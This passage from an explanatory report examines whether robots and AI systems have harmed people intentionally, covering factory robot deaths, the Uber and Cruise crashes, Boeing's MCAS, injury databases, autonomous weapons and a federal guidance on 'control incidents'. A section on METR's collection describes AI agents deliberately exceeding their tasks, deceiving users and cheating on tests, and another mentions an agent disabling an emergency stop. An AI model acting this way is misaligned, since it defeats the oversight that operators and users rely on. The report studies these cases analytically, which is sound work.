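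The same note describes two similar accidents. In one, a worker saw a faulty part on a conveyor next to a stationary loading robot, climbed up and lifted the part out. The robot's arm then pressed him down from behind. The investigators' best guess is that lifting the part had tripped a limit switch, which signals that something has reached a set position. In the other, an operator started a welding robot without noticing that a colleague was standing inside its working area to explain it to visitors.

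Kawaguchi and colleagues explain that a robot standing still may only be waiting for a signal. People treat it as though it were off and turn their backs on it, and it moves when somebody or something supplies the signal. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the robots chose when to move, as it might seem to a bystander.

Robots of this period also made movements that nobody had programmed. The note includes one car factory's list of examples. One arm shot upwards when someone turned off the hydraulic supply, and another swung in the wrong direction during a training session. The factory traced such faults mainly to valves, position sensors, circuit boards and human error. A malfunction can therefore look at least as much like an attack as a deliberate movement would.

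VentureBeat's *Robots can kill, but can they murder?* (2017) gives a very different version of Urada's death, in which the robot "identified him as a threat", pushed him into a machine and then returned to its duties. The accounts that rely on officials contain nothing like this. To recognise a threat, the robot would first have had to recognise a person, and in 1982 Kawaguchi and colleagues still described robots that detect people and respond safely as a future development. If the robot did go back to work, that would be normal for a repeating program that nothing had stopped. On the available evidence, Urada's robot was working as designed in a dangerous setting, and he may have started it himself.

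### The die-casting death of 1984

Investigators examined the next case much more closely. On 21 July 1984, a 34-year-old man in Michigan was operating a die-casting machine, which forms metal parts in a mould, and a robot that CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* identifies as a Unimate. The robot took each casting out of the machine, dipped it in a tank to cool and placed it in a press for trimming. It repeated this 27-step program about once a minute.

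At about 1 p.m. the operator entered the area the robot moved through. A safety rail protected two sides of the area. Opening its gate would have triggered an electrical interlock, but he could have climbed the rail or walked through one of two gaps, 32 and 19 inches wide. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) reports that he had an air hose with him, so his co-workers thought he might have been clearing scrap metal off the floor.

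As the robot turned, its back end pinned the operator against a steel pole that the company had installed to stop the arm if it moved erratically. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest. A worker at the next machine heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes and went to look. Co-workers tried to free the operator with the hand-held control box, but he remained pinned until the director of manufacturing used a second box from another robot. He died five days later from brain damage after his heart and breathing had stopped.

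According to Sanderson and colleagues, the robot kept pushing because it had not reached the next position in its program. This continued pressure is the detail that most resembles malice, but the robot would have made the same movement and swung past the pole if the man had not been there. None of the 27 steps depended on him. The operator had nicknamed the robot "Robby", and Sanderson and colleagues worry that workers who think of a robot as a teammate may pay less attention to safety.

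They conclude that the major factor may have been the victim's own behaviour, since he had attended a week's training and his colleagues had warned him about going inside. That seems a little hard on him. They also say that neither he nor the management had recognised the danger between the robot and the pole, and a rail with gaps is a poor barrier. CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* also lists the rail and the unrecognised hazard among the possible contributing factors. The robot was working as designed, but its setting was dangerous, partly because of a safety measure.

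Sanderson and colleagues call this the first publicly documented robot-related death in the United States, although Williams had died in the same state five years earlier. CDC makes the claim more cautiously, "based on information available to NIOSH". NIOSH heard about the 1984 death because a county coroner voluntarily reported it. Voluntary reporting could easily miss a death that became known through a lawsuit.

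The definition of a robot may also be part of the explanation. Sanderson and colleagues use an industry definition that begins with a "reprogrammable multi-functional manipulator", which fits an arm better than a vehicle in a storage rack. Kawaguchi and colleagues likewise left driverless carriers out of their study. Whichever explanation is right, Williams died before the 1984 case, which was the first in the US that NIOSH documented.

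Sanderson and colleagues also compared the case with four deaths in Japan. In their summary, all five victims had experience with robots and went in to fix a problem, and the robot struck each of them from behind. Williams's death fits most of this pattern too. People usually face what they are fixing, so being struck from behind is not in itself a sign of intent.

### A driverless forklift, 2015

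Later machines can often detect obstacles, which removes one danger but can create another. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, describes the death of a 45-year-old worker at a water-bottling company in Washington State in 2015. The company used driverless forklifts that navigated the warehouse using lasers and reflectors. When a forklift's sensors detected something in its path, the forklift sounded an alarm and stopped. It started moving again by itself once the object was gone.

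The worker heard the alarm and went to help. Investigators believe that a strip of plastic had torn off a pallet and stuck to the forks, and that he bent or knelt under the raised forks to pull it away. He had not first pressed the emergency stop, as the manufacturer's instructions required, and he was outside the area the sensor covered. When the plastic came free, the forklift resumed its job and lowered the forks onto him. Claims Journal's *NIOSH*, an insurance trade article on the same death, adds that a sticker on the machine warned people to stay clear of the forks, and that the plant later bought long-handled tools for cutting plastic.

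Unlike the die-casting robot, the forklift responded to its surroundings. It was designed to wait while an obstacle was present and continue once the obstacle was gone. The worker met that condition by removing the plastic, and the forklift had no information that anyone was under the forks. Every part worked as its designers intended, so this is again a dangerous setting. If anything, the design is evidence against a harmful aim, since the forklift would have stayed still if the sensor had detected him.

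### Uber in Tempe, 2018

The Uber crash is far better documented, because the car logged what it detected and planned to do. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat, but the software was driving.

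NTSB investigators used the car's data to reconstruct the last few seconds. Lidar, which appears in the table, measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary; not in the way |
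| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the way |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the way |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
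| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency, with braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds and gradual slowing begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | No new classification | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car detected Herzberg early enough but failed to determine that she was walking across the road. To predict where something is heading, software compares its present position with its earlier ones. Uber's system discarded the earlier positions whenever it reclassified an object, and it reclassified Herzberg several times. After each change, it assumed that an unknown object was stationary and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian because, according to the NTSB, its design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

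When the software finally detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, called action suppression, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard and calculate another path, or the operator was supposed to take over, although nothing alerted her that the second had begun. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if the maximum braking it was allowed could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

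The second in which the car suppressed braking probably contributed less to the crash than the four seconds of wrong predictions and Uber's limits on braking. Uber restricted both how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that braking within those limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the collision speed from 39 mph to between 32 and 35 mph.

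Volvo's emergency braking might well have saved Herzberg, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, its system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the rest. The result probably overstates the system's performance somewhat, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. Uber changed its software after the crash and, according to Fortune (2019), told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

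The car's system did not report any sensor or system failure, so the cause was its design and the reliance on a single operator to make up for that design's weaknesses. The operator was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, supervision and handling of inattentive operators as contributing factors. The other contributing factors it listed were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Fortune reports that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months earlier.

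The log entry at 1.5 seconds is the clearest evidence of what the car was trying to do. As soon as the software placed Herzberg partly in the car's lane, it planned a path around her. The plan failed because it assumed she was standing still. Hitting her served none of the car's goals, and the software could not have identified the coming collision as one with a pedestrian because it had never classified her as one.

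Prosecutors considered charges only against Uber and the car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez. An Arizona county attorney decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Endangerment is the less serious offence, but in Arizona it requires recklessness, while negligent homicide requires only negligence. Neither offence requires intent to hurt anyone.

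### Driverless cars with nobody at the wheel

The Uber car hit Herzberg before its software had correctly assessed the situation. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, caused some of the worst harm after a collision. A human driver in another car struck a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which had nobody inside. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved off to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

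The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the sequence for a review that Cruise commissioned, and found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car was programmed to move out of traffic after a side impact if it could, which is sensible when the damage is minor and stopping would block a lane. A camera on the left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view, but the software did not classify or track them as part of a person. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have realised that some kind of impact had happened and checked before driving on.

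Cruise's car dragged the woman as a side effect of pulling over, which it could have done just as well if she had been lying somewhere else. Its software had misclassified the collision, had no record of a person underneath, and was carrying out a designed response. The case resembles the fourth of the five causes, the pursuit of an assigned goal by a harmful route, in that the car had the goal of reaching the side of the road and chose an action that served it. It differs because an agent that disables an emergency stop to save time has a representation of the stop, while Cruise's software had none of the woman under the car.

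Prosecutors could establish human intent in this case, but only an intent to mislead a regulator about the injury afterwards. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The report, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, had left out the dragging.

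More recent cases involving Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, show that a driverless car can be "involved" in an accident without causing it. In January 2025 a speeding car with a human driver hit vehicles waiting at a San Francisco intersection and killed a man. One of the waiting vehicles was an empty Waymo.

A year later, on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car itself hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo says that its car detected the child as soon as the child emerged and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that a model of an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time. If the car was going too fast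 before it braked, that would be a fault in how it weighed risk, but the hard braking would still be good evidence that it was not trying to hit anyone.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes come closest to a physical struggle between people and a machine, because software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to bring it up. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

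The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle more like its predecessors. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, appeared too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted part of the tail to bring the nose down. It stopped when a pilot corrected this with a switch on the control column, but acted again five seconds later if the angle still appeared too high.

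MCAS took its reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. Indonesia's accident investigators found that on the Lion Air flight, that sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high because someone had calibrated it wrongly during an earlier repair. The false reading indicated that the nose was too high, so MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. The captain corrected this more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea. In Ethiopia, the sensor's reading jumped to a false value shortly after take-off, with the same effect.

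MCAS had an aim in the sense that a thermostat has one, which was to lower the angle of attack. Crashing did not serve that aim, and the software's calculations did not include the ground or the passengers. MCAS kept pushing the nose down after the pilots countered it, until the aircraft crashed, so the flight data alone could suggest that it was determined to bring the aircraft down. The previous day's flight on the same Lion Air aircraft suggests otherwise. MCAS activated then too, but that crew cut the electrical power to the tail's trim motor and flew on to their destination. The software did not look for another way to lower the nose. It would also have stopped by itself if the sensor had returned to a normal reading at any point.

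Two of the five causes apply here. The sensor malfunctioned, and MCAS, which a single bad reading could activate, did what its designers had specified. The phrase "overrode the pilots" can mislead because the designers had written the five-second restart into the system, and a pilot's correction reset it without signaling that the pilot disagreed.

Investigators for a US House committee reported in 2020 that, years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing still assumed that pilots would react within a few seconds, and left MCAS out of the manual it gave to airline crews. Someone who knew of the simulator result, understood how likely a false activation was and still let the design go ahead might have been reckless. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its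 pilots had deceived the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, about how MCAS worked. A jury acquitted the only one who stood trial. The charges concerned fraud, and prosecutors did not allege that anyone at Boeing had meant an aircraft to crash.

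## Injury counts and incident databases

An accident report can show why one person died, but not how typical the death was. Researchers have therefore searched large sets of records and counted every death or injury that involved a robot or an AI system. Their counts are useful for learning what people were doing when a machine hurt them, but reveal little about intent, mostly because the forms used to report the incidents have no place to record it.

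### Deaths at work

*Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths. Layne used a government register of deaths at work, which officials compile from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and other documents. The register has no separate code for robots, so he searched the short written account of each death for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", read the matches, and kept only those in which a robot had played a part.

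In 32 of the 41 cases (78 per cent), the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance. Where the account described the maintenance, the worker was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

This fits the individual investigations, in which people went in to fix something and the robot kept running its program. It isn't strong evidence against intent by itself, though, because 34 of the robots were stationary, and a hostile stationary robot could also reach only the people who came close to it. Investigators' findings about how particular machines worked are better evidence.

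Business Insurance, a trade publication, had earlier reported a higher NIOSH figure of 61 deaths for a shorter period, 1992 to 2015. Layne does not discuss the difference. The earlier figure is probably higher because it came from a keyword search without the case-by-case check that Layne did. Some of the accounts he rejected used the word "robot" only to describe the dead person's usual job.

Checking matches by hand can greatly change a total. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, began with 2,399 possible claims and kept 1,076 after three people reviewed each one. Their search terms were broader than Layne's and included "machine", so they probably returned more false matches.

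Layne thinks that 41 is still too low. He did not search for some words that could describe a robot, such as "manipulator", and many of the early accounts were very short. Only 53 per cent of his cases from 1992 to 2004 named the type of robot, compared with 91 per cent of the later ones. Cases that mentioned maintenance also doubled between the two periods, from 8 to 16, but this may be because officials recorded more detail, not because maintenance became more dangerous.

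### Injuries at work

US employers must tell OSHA when a work injury leads to an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital stay. Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in these reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of them, which caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues recommend guards and sensors that can detect a single hand or finger, as well as more detailed and structured accounts of each accident.

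Most of the Ohio claims were for less serious injuries. About 85 per cent involved only medical treatment or at most a week off work. Around a fifth were classed as overexertion and similar strains, which includes hurting your back while lifting part of a robot, so a "robot-related" injury doesn't necessarily involve a moving robot.

A machine-learning program assigned each Ohio claim to a type of event, based on an account of one to three sentences. The types come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose system Layne also used. One type covers violence and other injuries "by persons or animals", which can include a dog bite but not an attack by a robot. A robot attack would probably be coded as "contact with objects and equipment", as would an accident in which a worker's sleeve caught in a machine. Because the coding system has no category for robot violence, these figures would not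 show it even if it had occurred.

The counts also can't be converted into rates. Layne found between seven and nine deaths in each period of five or six years, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. Suresh and colleagues found that Ohio claims fell by 51 per cent over two decades. Both trends suggest that working near a given robot became safer, but neither study gives the data needed to calculate a rate, such as the number of robots in the workplaces it covers or the time people spent near them.

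### Surgical robots

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) covers 10,624 reports that the US Food and Drug Administration received between 2000 and 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. In some cases, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient.

These numbers are much larger than those for factories, but they are even weaker evidence of machine intent, because a surgeon controls the robot's movements from a console. One of the study's categories is "unintended operation" of instruments, where "unintended" refers to the surgeon's intentions. A report to the regulator also doesn't establish that the robot caused the harm, since patients can die during robotic surgery for other reasons.

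### A review of fatal AI incidents

Lauri Tuovinen's *Death by AI*, a 2026 conference paper, covers a wider range of systems. Tuovinen searched two public databases for words such as "fatal", "kill" and "suicide". He added cases from a third, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compiles by using AI to classify news articles. Working alone, he sorted the results into five groups: robots, essential services, hazardous guidance, algorithmic recommendations and conversational agents.

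Robots were the largest group, with over 50 incidents. Well over 30 of these were fatal accidents involving autonomous vehicles, mostly Teslas, and it is often unclear whether Autopilot was on. About 15 incidents involved robotic weapons or other military uses, and in almost all of those a person decided to attack. Tuovinen warns that the total for robots is somewhat misleading, because many of the machines had no AI. His search also picked up incidents that could have killed someone but did not, such as a chatbot giving unsafe advice that nobody is known to have followed.

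Tuovinen writes at the start of the paper that existing AI systems "have no intentions or emotions and therefore no hostility". He offers no argument for this, and his method could not have shown it to be wrong, so readers can't cite the review as finding that AI has never killed intentionally. Yet he describes one theme in the academic literature as "autonomous AI systems deliberately inflicting harm", with driverless cars and autonomous weapons as the examples. He presumably means that such a system might select whom to harm according to its design, which would count as intention under some of the less demanding theories.

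### How databases code intent

Some databases have a field for intent. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI, uses the cause and intent labels that Slattery and colleagues developed for their repository of AI risks.

In July 2017, a security robot patrolling an office complex in Washington, D.C. went down some steps and into a fountain. The AI Incident Database lists the cause as "AI" and the intent as "Unintentional". In August 2015, someone in Philadelphia destroyed hitchBOT, a talking robot that could not move by itself and relied on strangers for lifts. The database's entry for this case, *Incident 458*, lists the cause as "Human" and the intent as "Intentional".

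Both pairs of labels look right, but the intent field describes how a harm was reported and doesn't establish whether it was intentional. Coders record whether the harm is "presented" as an expected or unexpected result of pursuing some goal. Many news stories about the fountain joked that the robot had killed itself, while one said its recorded data pointed to an accident. If reporters had told the suicide story seriously and nobody had looked at the data, a coder could have followed the definition correctly and chosen "Intentional".

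The hospital delivery robot injured someone only as a side effect, but a coder could reasonably label the injury "AI, Intentional" because "expected" also covers harm that nobody aimed at.

The labels for hitchBOT were also machine-generated, according to its entry, and their errors show why it is risky to add up such labels without reading the entries. The robot's destruction is listed under "Lack of capability or robustness", a category for failures of AI systems, although vandalism is not really a failure of the robot's AI. A standard sentence in the entry says that hitchBOT's two creators deployed an AI system "which harmed" them, so a literal reader would take the robot to be the attacker. One of the news reports attached to the fountain entry is about an unrelated military offensive in Libya.

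Other schemes rule out machine intent in advance. A slide from In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, divides AI incidents into unintentional and intentional. The unintentional incidents include user error and "unauthorized decisions", while the intentional ones include backdoors, data poisoning and other attacks by people on AI systems. Anyone using this division would have to classify an agent's knowing violation of a rule as unintentional. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from the US standards institute, similarly refers to harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions" without specifying whose intention is missing.

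### Control incidents

Three US agencies avoided this problem in October 2026 by asking who gave the instructions. They were NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, which is responsible for protecting civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It calls the technology "super intelligence" (SI), but its definition of an SI agent would fit any generative model that uses tools to pursue a goal.

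A "control incident" happens when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator has set on the task, or the measures that keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an agent obeys commands that an attacker hid in a web page, the agencies treat the action as instructed. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not.

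In the warehouse example, an agent that turned off the emergency stop to save time would cause a control incident even if nobody was near the robot. If a colleague steered the robot into someone, that would not be a control incident, because the robot would be following his directions. The category helps separate what a machine did without being told from what people told it to do, whether or not anyone was injured.

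But an uninstructed action isn't necessarily intentional. An agent that misread its permissions and turned off the stop by mistake could also cause a control incident. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article about the guidance, recommends that incident records separate observed behaviour from researchers' guesses about what the agent intended. This seems right, especially since an agent's own explanation of its conduct may be wrong.

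### METR's 44 incidents

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a stricter condition for inclusion. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which METR judged that agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* dates the report behind the collection to May 2026, before that summer's most serious agent attacks became public.

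Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own tests of what models can do, 24 come from public documents, and companies shared the last two anonymously. METR believes most of the 24 public cases happened during real use. It left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, which makes the collection more informative about what agents do without such provocation.

METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Twenty-five cases involved both. In five, the agent did something that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in these cases took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs.

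This collection comes closer than the others described here to recording intention in a machine. However, METR included only cases it had judged deliberate, so the collection can't show what share of agents' errors are deliberate. An agent can also go beyond its task, or cheat on a test to deceive its user, without intending to hurt anyone.

The numbers don't measure how often such incidents happen. METR found more than 100 instances of successful cheating in its own tests and kept the ones it thought most interesting after a quick review. Twenty-one of the 24 public cases come from documents Anthropic published about its own models, which may only mean that Anthropic discloses more than its competitors. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

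An AI agent searched the public documents for incidents, and Claude Opus 4.7 assigned the finer scores within each level of severity. Seven of the incidents involved Opus 4.7, so it was partly grading its own conduct. Many of the public descriptions are very short, which METR says makes them harder to grade and interpret.

The Decoder reports that METR has since asked AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind the most serious incidents and how training produced them. It wants independent researchers to be able to re-run the models in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

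## Weapons that select their own targets

Unlike factory robots and driverless cars, weapons are usually used by people who want to cause harm. Disputes about armed drones and missiles are mostly over how much of the target selection the machine did, and whether that gave it an intention of its own.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* explains that the user of such a weapon doesn't choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. Even a weapon with no intelligence, such as a landmine, can meet this definition, because nobody chooses who steps on it.

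### The Patriot shootdowns in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them by computer and launches missiles to destroy them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

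The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The criteria included an object's flight profile and whether it answered an electronic challenge called identification friend or foe (IFF). They were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent.

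The Tornado failed to answer the challenge because its IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The Patriot battery could also have tried a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it.

The crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide. They could have held their fire, and the inquiry thought the computer would then probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of what else was in the sky. They fired, and US Central Command called it "perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

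A human decision therefore killed the two men on board, but it was based on the computer's misclassification of their aircraft as a missile. The crew meant to destroy a missile, which has nobody inside, so they didn't intend to kill anyone. Because of the same error, the computer wasn't targeting the airmen either.

There are conflicting accounts of the second shootdown. On 2 April a Patriot killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 over central Iraq. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and that each report made the other operators more confident. The command centre then ordered two missiles launched.

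Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He writes that radar interference had produced a track for a ballistic missile that didn't exist. After the Tornado's loss, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before a battery fired. When the false track appeared, the officer directing the battalion ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the Patriot missile approached, it switched on its own seeker, searched for the ballistic missile and found White's jet instead.

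If Hawley is right, nobody decided to fire, and no person or computer had picked out White's jet before the launch. Hawley had studied the case for the Army and read documents from the official inquiries, but he published this version 14 years later. His earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), describes the jet more simply as misclassified. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, thought there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed in such incidents.

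The Patriot could make these mistakes while classifying almost everything correctly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles. The two fatal errors amounted to roughly one for every 20,000 sorties, but 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units. The system let nearly all friendly aircraft pass, which is evidence that it was not hostile to them.

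### The gun at Lohatla, 2007

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 at an army training centre in Lohatla, South Africa. The defence minister described the sequence to parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007). Eight twin-barrelled 35mm guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, firing at targets on the ground. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, it swung all the way to the left and fired a short burst along the line of guns.

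Some people suspected the software. Richard Young, an engineer who ran a defence company, told the South African technology news site ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials in the 1990s. He had also heard that the manufacturer, Oerlikon, had warned that this model was not designed for fully automatic control. South Africa was under an arms embargo at the time and had automated the guns without Oerlikon's help. Young thought that faulty software and missing safeguards had probably both contributed.

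A military board of inquiry instead blamed a mechanical failure, a broken connection between the gearbox that turns the gun and a lever on its drive. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa about a similar failure in another country. The board and the police ruled out a software fault and human negligence, according to *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008).

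The mechanical explanation has better support. The sheared pins are physical evidence, and the minister said that the crews had set the guns to manual, a mode in which the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrels in place. It is harder to accept that nobody was negligent. Young pointed out that metal end-stops should have kept the gun from turning that far, whatever made it swing, but seemed to have been missing. Outsiders also had difficulty checking the board's work. In Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, an opposition politician was still asking for the board's report well after the inquiry had ended.

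Whichever explanation is right, the gun malfunctioned. In manual mode it had no part in choosing targets, so Lohatla is not a case of a weapon selecting its victims. The word "computerised" in early news reports could easily suggest otherwise.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives and dives onto its target. An operator can fly it, or it can steer itself using machine vision. It became famous because of two paragraphs in a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021).

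The panel described how Turkish-backed forces loyal to the Government of National Accord drove back those of General Khalifa Haftar. It wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

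Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) read the panel as implying that soldiers had probably died, but the panel's wording is weaker than that. Because of the "or", readers can't tell which kind of aircraft carried out any particular attack. The remark about programming describes what the weapons could do without an operator, and the panel didn't state that a Kargu-2 had attacked anyone while operating that way. The two paragraphs also don't give the time, place or victim of any Kargu-2 attack.

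The second paragraph uses the phrase "significant casualties", but to refer to Pantsir anti-aircraft systems that Haftar's side was using. An article from The Verge, reprinted in the ICRC's casebook, applies the phrase to Haftar's forces as a whole, but notes that the panel never said outright that anyone had been killed. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from the US military academy at West Point, reads the report the same way.

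The panel was monitoring an arms embargo. To establish a violation, it had to show that Turkey had sent the Kargu-2 to Libya, but not whom the drone had killed or whether anyone was controlling it at the time. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that the manufacturer, STM, later denied that the drone could strike autonomously. STM had an obvious interest in denying this, but the panel's two paragraphs do not disprove the denial. An autonomous killing in Libya is possible but unconfirmed.

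### Drones without a radio link

In Ukraine, both sides now routinely use drones that steer themselves for the last few seconds. An operator still finds, chooses and marks the target, and the software keeps the drone on course if jamming cuts the radio link.

The best evidence of a drone selecting its own target comes from Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front line. On 6 July 2026, Russian forces launched a small fixed-wing drone, along with about five others, towards a petrol station there. It missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering. Three civilians died, including a 19-year-old student.

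The New York Times published an investigation of the attack on 24 August. According to the Hindustan Times' summary, the drones had cameras but no antennas to communicate with an operator. Two of them contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by Nvidia. The computer was not encrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read the terrain images the drone used for navigation and the code specifying what it had been trained to attack. They concluded that operators had sent the drone to the area without marking a target, and that its software had most likely chosen the station's propane tanks.

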